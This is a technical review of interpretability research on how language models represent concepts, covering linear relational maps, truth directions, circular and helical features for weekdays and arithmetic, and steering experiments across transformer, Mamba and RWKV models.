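Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let s be a middle-layer activation at the last token of "France", and let o be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "Paris". The layers in between compute some nonlinear function, o = F(s). The relation counts as linear if one matrix W and one offset b approximate F for every country:

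o ≈ βWs + b.

Hernandez and colleagues get W by differentiating the model itself rather than by fitting a probe. At each of eight example countries, they calculate how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then average the results. The offset b is the average of F(s) − Ws. These derivatives underestimate how much o changes from one country to another, so the researchers multiply W by a factor β (2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J).

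The map also gives each answer a direction. The model scores "Paris" by multiplying o by that token's vector u. Leaving normalisation aside, the score is

u·(βWs + b) = β(Wᵀu)·s + u·b,

so Wᵀu is a direction for "has Paris as its capital". Word-vector arithmetic is the special case in which the map adds the same vector to every country. That version worked much worse, as did the full map when the researchers applied it to the subject's starting vector.

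The researchers evaluated the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same next token as the model for subjects outside the eight examples. For capitals it was 0.84–0.87, depending on the wording of the prompt. Causality is how often an edit to s makes the model give a chosen new answer. The researchers calculated the edit by inverting the map, Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o), using an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W. For capitals the edit worked 92–94% of the time.

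Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and found that 48% had linear maps that recovered the model's answers for most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, even though the model could name the chief executives of dozens of companies. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at one layer.

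Mostly the same relations were linear in other models. The rank correlation of faithfulness across relations was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA.

### How often the training data pair the two names

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked in the training data for the cause of these differences. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. Anyone can reconstruct OLMo's training batches, so for OLMo they counted every training sequence that contained both names in a fact, at each stage of training. For GPT-J they counted whole documents in its training dataset, the Pile. A text that mentions France and Paris counts even if it is about football, so the counts only approximate how often the fact itself appears in the data.

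The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its linear map. The correlation was weaker for the number of times the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) appeared. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a subject and object had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Some relations below these thresholds also became linear.

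The threshold was stable during training. Merullo and colleagues tested eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and relations above the threshold usually had good linear maps even at the earliest checkpoint. Knowing the facts was not enough to produce a good map. The final OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but the edit succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

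This suggests that a new model's training data should predict its linear relations better than its model family does. Training on more text of the same kind makes every pair appear more often, so newer generations should have more linear relations. For example, a pair that appears 200 times per trillion tokens reaches 1,000 occurrences after five trillion. But the evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues could not afford to retrain models on altered data. Three models are also too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

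A related prediction was tested across models. A regression trained on OLMo used measurements of GPT-J's maps to estimate how often an object's name appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression that used answer probabilities and accuracy.

### What the subject already evokes

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the mapping on a later model, OLMo 3 7B. The contrast persisted, with faithfulness of 0.88 for capitals, though on fewer than ten test countries, and 0.05 for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between faithfulness and co-occurrence was only 0.46. This isn't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, which is an ordinary correlation between causality and co-occurrence counts within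 training sequences.

Another measure predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues used the prompt "{name} is known for" to estimate which words the model was likely to produce about each subject, then checked how highly the model's answer to the relation ranked among them. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the prompt doesn't mention the relation. In six other models, including Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. A relation may therefore be linear when the subject's activation already makes the answer a likely output. Frequent pairing in the training data could produce that effect, so the two explanations are compatible.

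An experiment on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city supports this reading. Rohweder and colleagues combined the offset b for capitals with the matrix W for largest cities and got the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as with the matrix for capitals. With the offset alone, they got none. So the offset seems to specify the relation, while the matrix supplies information about the country that can be used to find either city.

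In the same experiment, OLMo 3 gave the correct capital for all 22 countries, but the capital map got only 12 right. The map gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. It did worse on countries that appear less often in text, as the frequency account predicts.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead because they check only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo 3's answer about where they studied began with "University", which a map can reproduce without identifying the institution. Presidents' birth years initially scored 1.000 because the first token from both the model and the map was a space.

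### Softmax and the training objective

Frequency may explain which relations become linear, but not why the form should be linear at all. One explanation starts from how a model turns its final activation into probabilities. If λ(x) is the final activation for text x and γ(y) is the vector for token y, the softmax function gives

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log odds by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the text. Kiho Park and colleagues (2023) used this to define a linear concept. Under their definition, a vector represents gender if adding it makes the female word more likely without changing unrelated odds, such as those of "king" against the French "roi".

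The formula leaves the angles between token vectors undetermined. As Xiong (2026) explains in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, transforming the token vectors by any invertible matrix A and the activations by A⁻ᵀ leaves every probability unchanged. For example, let A send the perpendicular token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. A⁻ᵀ then sends the activation (2, 3) to (2, 1), and the two tokens' scores remain 2 and 3. Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a "causal inner product", a choice of A that makes the vectors for concepts that can vary independently perpendicular.

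Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied why training produces linear representations of concepts. According to Merullo and colleagues' summary, linear structure forms when word frequencies in the data meet a certain condition, and gradient descent (the standard training procedure) favours it even when they don't.

The softmax formula involves only the final activation, whereas most of the probing evidence comes from middle layers. The training objective is also the same for capitals and chief executives, so it can't by itself explain why one relation is linear and the other isn't, and the difference must come from the data.

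### Linear connections inside the network

The architecture could explain linear structure in the middle layers too. Attention modules use a nonlinear function to choose which tokens to read, but they copy information between tokens through linear maps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that any feature passed through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

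Their theorem proves less than this suggests, because it assumes that a linear function can already recover the feature in every context. A fixed direction follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem doesn't address why the assumption holds for so many features, which still needs explaining.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in some training runs, where the model had arranged the numbers in a regular circular structure. A linear output layer therefore seems to encourage linearly readable answers, though a network without one can solve the task without them. But the softmax account also assumes a linear output layer, so the result doesn't distinguish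 between the two explanations.

Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's own activation points along the direction for its concept. In Llama 3 8B, they used activations for the names of five countries to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without training. Accuracy was 83%, but this is optimistic because it is for the best attention head. For six emotions, the best head reached 52%, compared with 17% for guessing.

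### A truth direction in a one-layer model

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) showed step by step how a direction that encodes truth can form. The explanation starts from the fact that false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better.

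They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subject–attribute pairs, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Training had two phases:

1. **Memorisation.** Within 1,000 batches, the model had learned the correct attributes. It predicted them with near certainty even after a false first pair.
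2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair.

The direction depends on normalisation, the step that rescales an activation to a standard length. The model learned vectors for a subject and its correct attribute that roughly cancel when attention averages them, while a wrong attribute leaves a remainder. Suppose true sequences end up at (1, 0) and false ones at (1, 3) or (1, −3). No linear function can separate them, because the true point lies midway between the false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves the false points to (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). A threshold on the first coordinate then separates true from false. In the trained model, too, linear probes applied before normalisation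 did no better than always guessing the more common class, but those applied after it succeeded.

Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, but they saw the same two phases in small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on ordinary sentences about one relation at a time. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a fact was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. This supports the idea that the model uses a truth direction to adjust how much it relies on its context, but it doesn't test the cancellation mechanism. The toy model also doesn't explain why one direction should work across unrelated topics, since it has only one kind of fact.

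### Categories within categories

Some relations form chains, such as Osaka being in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia in Asia. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed that such hierarchies appear as right angles in the space of token vectors. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal".

Right angles are weak evidence, however, because they are common in high dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 4,096 numbers is typically about 0.016 in size. Averaging can produce the proposed pattern too. Give four animal words vectors of length 1 along four perpendicular axes, and let each category be the average of its members. If two of the words are birds, then

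animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), bird = (½, ½, 0, 0), bird − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼).

The dot product of the first and last vectors is 0, so they are perpendicular, but any two of the four words would have given the same result. The example doesn't refute Park and colleagues' proposal, because they estimate category vectors in a more elaborate way, but it shows that the test needs a comparison with arbitrary groups of words.

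In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on activations from intermediate layers. They fitted maps like those of Hernandez and colleagues from each item to its parent category, with a separate map for each level of five hierarchies (locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms). They then tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting, such as Asia and Africa when the maps were fitted on the other continents. To test for a causal effect, they subtracted the original parent's direction, added another parent's direction, and checked whether the model now ranked the new parent above the original.

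| Model | Accuracy, average of five hierarchies | Causality, average of five hierarchies | Causality, organisms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Categories can therefore be decoded linearly in both families, but the interventions are much less reliable, especially in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features this model uses to predict the category may not be linear. The model could also be recovering the original category from information that the edit did not remove.

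The maps worked best when the researchers restricted them to about 150–250 of the several thousand dimensions in each activation. Maps trained on one hierarchy often decoded another, but their interventions rarely transferred, which suggests that the directions affecting the output differ between, for example, places and people. The subspaces also overlapped less across hierarchies, but this is weaker evidence because two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by only about 5% on the measure used.

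Sakata and colleagues also report that the five hierarchies have similar shapes. On their measure of shape, the distance between two hierarchies is 0.3–2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and ordinary nouns. But the category vectors had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns' activations came straight from the model, so some of the similarity may come from that processing.

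## Circles, helices and cones, where one direction is not enough

Unlike latitudes and dates, the days of the week have no lowest or highest value, because Sunday leads back to Monday. Suppose a model places the seven days on a circle of radius 1, spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart:

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
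| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Projecting on Monday's direction gives the first number, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No direction can give the cyclic order, because a line would have to put two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

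A linear classifier can nevertheless pick out any single day. Only Monday has a first number above 0.8, and the same threshold works for every other day along its own direction. Seven such probes would each have an AUROC of 1, and nothing in those scores would reveal that the seven directions share a plane. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, would recover the whole circle. The day of the week is therefore linearly decodable but not one-dimensional. (Small recurrent networks can depart further from the hypothesis, by storing items in the length of a vector instead of its direction.)

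When the days of the week lie on a circle, steering a model one day later requires a rotation, because no single vector moves every day to the next. For example, if the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, not Saturday.

### Irreducible features and how to search for them

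A feature with two dimensions may only be two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for this. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of a place as an example.
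- **Mixture:** the feature is a blend of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. A circle isn't separable, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values.

Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations, that one coordinate gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a thin band around a line. If the seven days above are equally common, the mixture index is 2/7, because no line passes through more than two of them. If each day had its own axis, the index would be 6/7, because six of the seven days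 would have a value of zero on any given axis. Irreducible features have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few dictionary directions. An autoencoder learns matrices E and D that minimise, over many activations x,

|x − D·ReLU(Ex)|² + λ × (number of dictionary directions in use),

where the columns of D are the directions. Two directions could span a circle, but both would have to be in use for almost every point. The penalty makes it cheaper to learn many directions around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so a circle should show up as a cluster in the dictionary. Engels and colleagues clustered the directions, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and computed the two scores.

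Researchers found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also found circles for the days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 clusters on the combined scores, but the researchers had already picked them out by eye. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

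### Intervening on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, or what month is four months from January.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

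For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the token that names the starting day. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activations to a point on the unit circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 worked nearly as well as the fitted one. It also worked at layer 6, where the map fitted at layer 8 failed.

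Mistral and Llama therefore read the starting day from this plane. Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this suggestion in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main results, which come from Llama, count against it. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as far as clock times did.

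They then steered the day halfway towards its neighbour, which changed Llama's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute. An equally large step along a direction outside the weekday plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't put activations between those days on the circle either. As sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" gave the two days more equal weight, activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the days looked widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven together. Subtracting that shift left seven separate clusters.

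Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven states that happen to lie in a circle. Days are discrete, so the conclusion may not extend to colours or other continuous concepts. The finding also complicates a proposal to steer along curves instead of straight lines. A straight path from Monday to Thursday in the toy circle passes close to the centre, through a point that corresponds to no day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve of its activations kept them closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also describes steering along fitted curves, including one through the weekdays that changed behaviour smoothly. Gupta and colleagues, however, found such smooth changes only when they intervened near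 the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then jumped to the next.

### A helix for addition

Numbers do have a natural order, and a line would seem to suit them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line combined with several circles in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and

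cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle plus a line makes a helix, and they call this version with four circles a generalised helix. Each circle works like a dial. The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on the period-10 dial because they have the same last digit, but they have different positions on the period-100 dial. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15, the period-10 dial turns 7/10 and then 5/10 of the way round and ends at 2/10, the position for a last digit of 2. The period-100 dial ends at 42/100.

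To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's estimate for the right one. They measured how much the score of the right answer rose:

| What replaced the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The true activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine quantities) | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
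| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a (nine terms) | 3.09 |

Most of the helix's effect in GPT-J comes from its circular components. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. In three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

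The same paper shows that a line alone is too imprecise for addition. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Even with an R² that high, the typical error is about 1.6, which is too large to distinguish 42 from 43. The probes for place and date had R² values of at most about 0.9, which is accurate enough for a rough map but far too imprecise for arithmetic.

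In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9–14. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. GPT-J's mistakes fit this account, since over 70% of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10, which leaves the period-10 component correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine the angles. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. They attribute this to the different design of Llama's MLPs.

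Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for months and weekdays as for ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the month question into "6+8=", the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

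The addition happens largely in 28 neurons of one MLP, at layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group writes to the dial with the same period. Llama's MLPs multiply pairs of signals, and on the calendar questions about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each number. That would suit the task, because the cosine of a sum depends on products: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

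At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found no circle of period 7 or 12 for the answer. One appears only around layers 22–25, after the model has computed the sum. This changes what the intervention by Engels and colleagues shows, at least in Llama. The weekday circle carries the day given in the question to later layers, but the model doesn't rotate the circle to find the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and don't assume that others work the same way.

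### The periodic table, colours and years

In the periodic table, properties recur as atomic number rises, so a spiral would be a natural way to arrange the elements. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for one in Llama 3.1 70B. They fitted a linear map from layer-20 activations for 50 elements to coordinates such as (cos θ, sin θ, r), where r is the atomic number and θ depends on the element's column in the table. They used an element's coordinates to predict its activation, replaced the real activation with the prediction, and checked what atomic number the model gave.

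| Arrangement | Answers within 2 of the truth | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.96 |
| Grid (number, column, row) | 48% | 0.92 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.88 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.85 |

The spiral beats a grid that also has three coordinates, and shuffling the angles ruins its performance, so the angle carries information. But the line gives the highest correlation, because the spiral's errors, though fewer, are larger. A variant whose radius grows with r did slightly better than the plain spiral (72%). It also reached 48% on the numbers 1 to 50 in prompts that didn't mention elements, so some of the effect may concern numbers rather than chemistry.

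Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general account of such shapes. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as calendar years and the number of years separating them. They assume that a model maps the values to directions continuously and one-to-one, and that for nearby values, cosine similarity falls in a consistent way as distance grows. Under these assumptions, they prove that lengths along the resulting curve are proportional to distances between the values, though straight-line distances may not be.

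The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 follow such a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they aren't evenly spaced. Distances along the curve fit the logarithm of (2019 − year) much better than the year itself, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up 4.6 times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues also found loops for colours and for dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, though the match with distances on the colour wheel was weak. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports arrangements resembling human perception of colour, pitch, taste and emotion in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, most clearly in their middle layers.

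A timeline could be straight, so it needs explaining why a model would bend it. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending lets the next layer read more from it with a linear function. Let z run from 0 to 1 over the century. With z alone, a linear classifier can only separate earlier years from later ones. If the activation also has a coordinate for z², the classifier

1.1z − z² > 0.3

picks out exactly the values between 0.5 and 0.6, which are the 1950s. A model with such a curve still has a direction along which the date increases. So the accurate linear probes for dates don't show that the timeline is straight, only that one of its coordinates rises steadily with time.

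### Cones of directions for truth

The truth direction may also be one of several. Bürger and colleagues had already described truth with two directions, one of which flips with negation. A concept cone is a different idea. It starts from k perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ and includes every combination

λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

Every direction in a cone should change the same behaviour. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied cones to truth in chat models from two families. Other researchers had introduced cones to study how models refuse requests.

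They asked the models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then optimised directions to make the model say "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed, while leaving its responses to unrelated instructions unchanged. To test a cone, they sampled 64 random directions from it and measured how often intervening with them switched the answer. The first column of results is for a single direction.

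| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

In the three larger models, many different directions can switch the answer, but it is less clear that they represent truth. Adding them pushes the model towards "Yes" and removing them pushes it towards "No", as a direction for agreement also would. Negated statements, or questions where "Yes" means false, could distinguish truth from agreement, but Yu and colleagues didn't use any. They found that other answer words, such as "true" and "false", made no significant difference, so the directions are at least not tied to one pair of words.

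Yu and colleagues also point out that only the first direction in each cone overlaps with the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, the first direction's cosine similarity with the difference of means was between 0.12 and 0.23. The other directions' similarities were around one billionth, far smaller than random directions would typically have. Similarities this small suggest that the procedure kept those directions perpendicular to the difference of means, so the lack of overlap isn't independent evidence that truth has further dimensions.

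Finding a cone for truth also does not show that truth is irreducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues. Five directions that can each change an answer could be five separate one-dimensional features, such as certainty or agreement, or five routes to the same output. Hewitt's counterexamples showed that optimisation easily finds vectors with a chosen effect. Yu and colleagues failed to find a meaningful cone for sentiment, a concept for which researchers had found good evidence of a single direction.

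### Circles from word statistics

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues replied in March 2026 with *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which explains many of these shapes without multidimensional features. They returned to the toy networks that had demonstrated superposition. Earlier experiments with those networks mostly used features that occur independently, so any overlap between them was noise. But words in real text are correlated. "Christmas" is more likely when "December" is present, and a network can save space by using each word's feature to help detect the other.

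The four seasons show how correlation alone can produce a circle. Suppose that the strength of association is 1 between a season and itself, ½ between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table of associations is

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Summer | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
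| Winter | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) leaves the vector unchanged, so both are principal components with a weight of 1. The only others are (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same value for every season, and (1, −1, 1, −1), which has a weight of 0. Plotting each season by its values on the two components with a weight of 1 puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie in order around a circle, even though the only input was how often the four words occur together.

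Prieto and colleagues found the same with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage, then trained a network to compress each yes-or-no list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near their associated months. A linear function could still recover whether each month was present, with an R² of 0.98. When they let a network use more numbers, the circle disappeared and the months moved to perpendicular directions.

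*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* reaches a similar conclusion by proof. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, their word vectors must lie on a circle. Removing every sentence that mentions two months does not destroy the circle, because the use of other words also varies with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the symmetries of major and minor chords.

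This reply explains GPT-2 well, since GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't calculate with it. It also fits the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found, because compressing seven yes-or-no features doesn't require a model to represent anything between them. The interventions in Mistral and Llama are compatible with it too. They show that later layers read the day from a plane, but that plane could hold either one circular feature or seven compressed ones. The definition of irreducibility can't distinguish these two cases, since it concerns only how activations are distributed and not how the model uses them.

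Addition is harder to explain by word statistics. They may have placed the input numbers on circles, but the sum also appears on these circles at the last token before the model writes it, and particular neurons compute its position on each. Prieto and colleagues accept that some shapes arise because a network needs the values for a calculation. They trained one network on modular addition and another to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data without such word correlations. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map. Keeping only the dimensions that encode those values left accuracy above 93% in both networks, while removing them reduced it to 3% for addition and 22% for directions. Among the shapes found in language models, only the helix has comparable evidence, which is most complete in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B.

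## Recurrent, state-space and mixture-of-experts models

Apart from the sentiment neuron of 2017, almost all of the evidence on linear concept representations comes from transformers that send every token through the same weights. Some newer models work differently, even within familiar families. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) classes Qwen3.5-2B as a hybrid of attention and recurrence. If linear directions come from learning to predict text, they should appear in these designs too.

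### How the designs differ

In a standard transformer, attention can look back at every earlier token. A recurrent network, such as the one with the sentiment neuron, has only its state, the fixed-size vector that it updates at each token:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the vector for the current token. Anything the network will need later has to fit in the state.

Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, has a residual stream like a transformer's, but a single block replaces the attention module and MLP in each layer. The block works in four steps:

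1. It projects the token's activation into two vectors.
2. It mixes the first vector with those of the last few tokens (a convolution), which gives uₜ.
3. It updates a state, sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, and reads from it, yₜ = Cₜsₜ. The matrices depend on the current token, so some tokens leave a stronger trace than others.
4. It multiplies yₜ by a gate computed from the second vector, projects the result and adds it to the residual stream.

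RWKV, another recurrent design, alternates a module that carries a state from token to token with one that works like an MLP.

A mixture-of-experts transformer keeps attention but replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router computes a score for each expert, r = Wh, where h is the token's residual-stream vector, and only the few highest-scoring experts process the token. Each row of W is a direction in the residual stream, so the router works like a set of linear probes learned during training.

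| Design | What carries information between tokens | Where a probe can go |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Attention | Residual stream, module outputs |
| Simple recurrent network | State | State |
| Mamba, RWKV | State (and convolution in Mamba) | Residual stream, block outputs, state |
| Mixture of experts | Attention | Residual stream, router scores, neurons in an expert, expert outputs |

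The residual stream is easy to read at the wrong point in a Mamba model. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream from before that output is added, so a researcher who saves only the stream is reading one block too early. The resulting error was 31% of the activation vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

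### Steering and reading Mamba and RWKV

The broadest comparison is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024). They paired Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

The steering vectors were differences in mean activations, computed from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. Steering worked best at the middle layers in every model, but even there it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either. RWKV responded less to steering than Llama 2 did, but more consistently as the steering strength increased.

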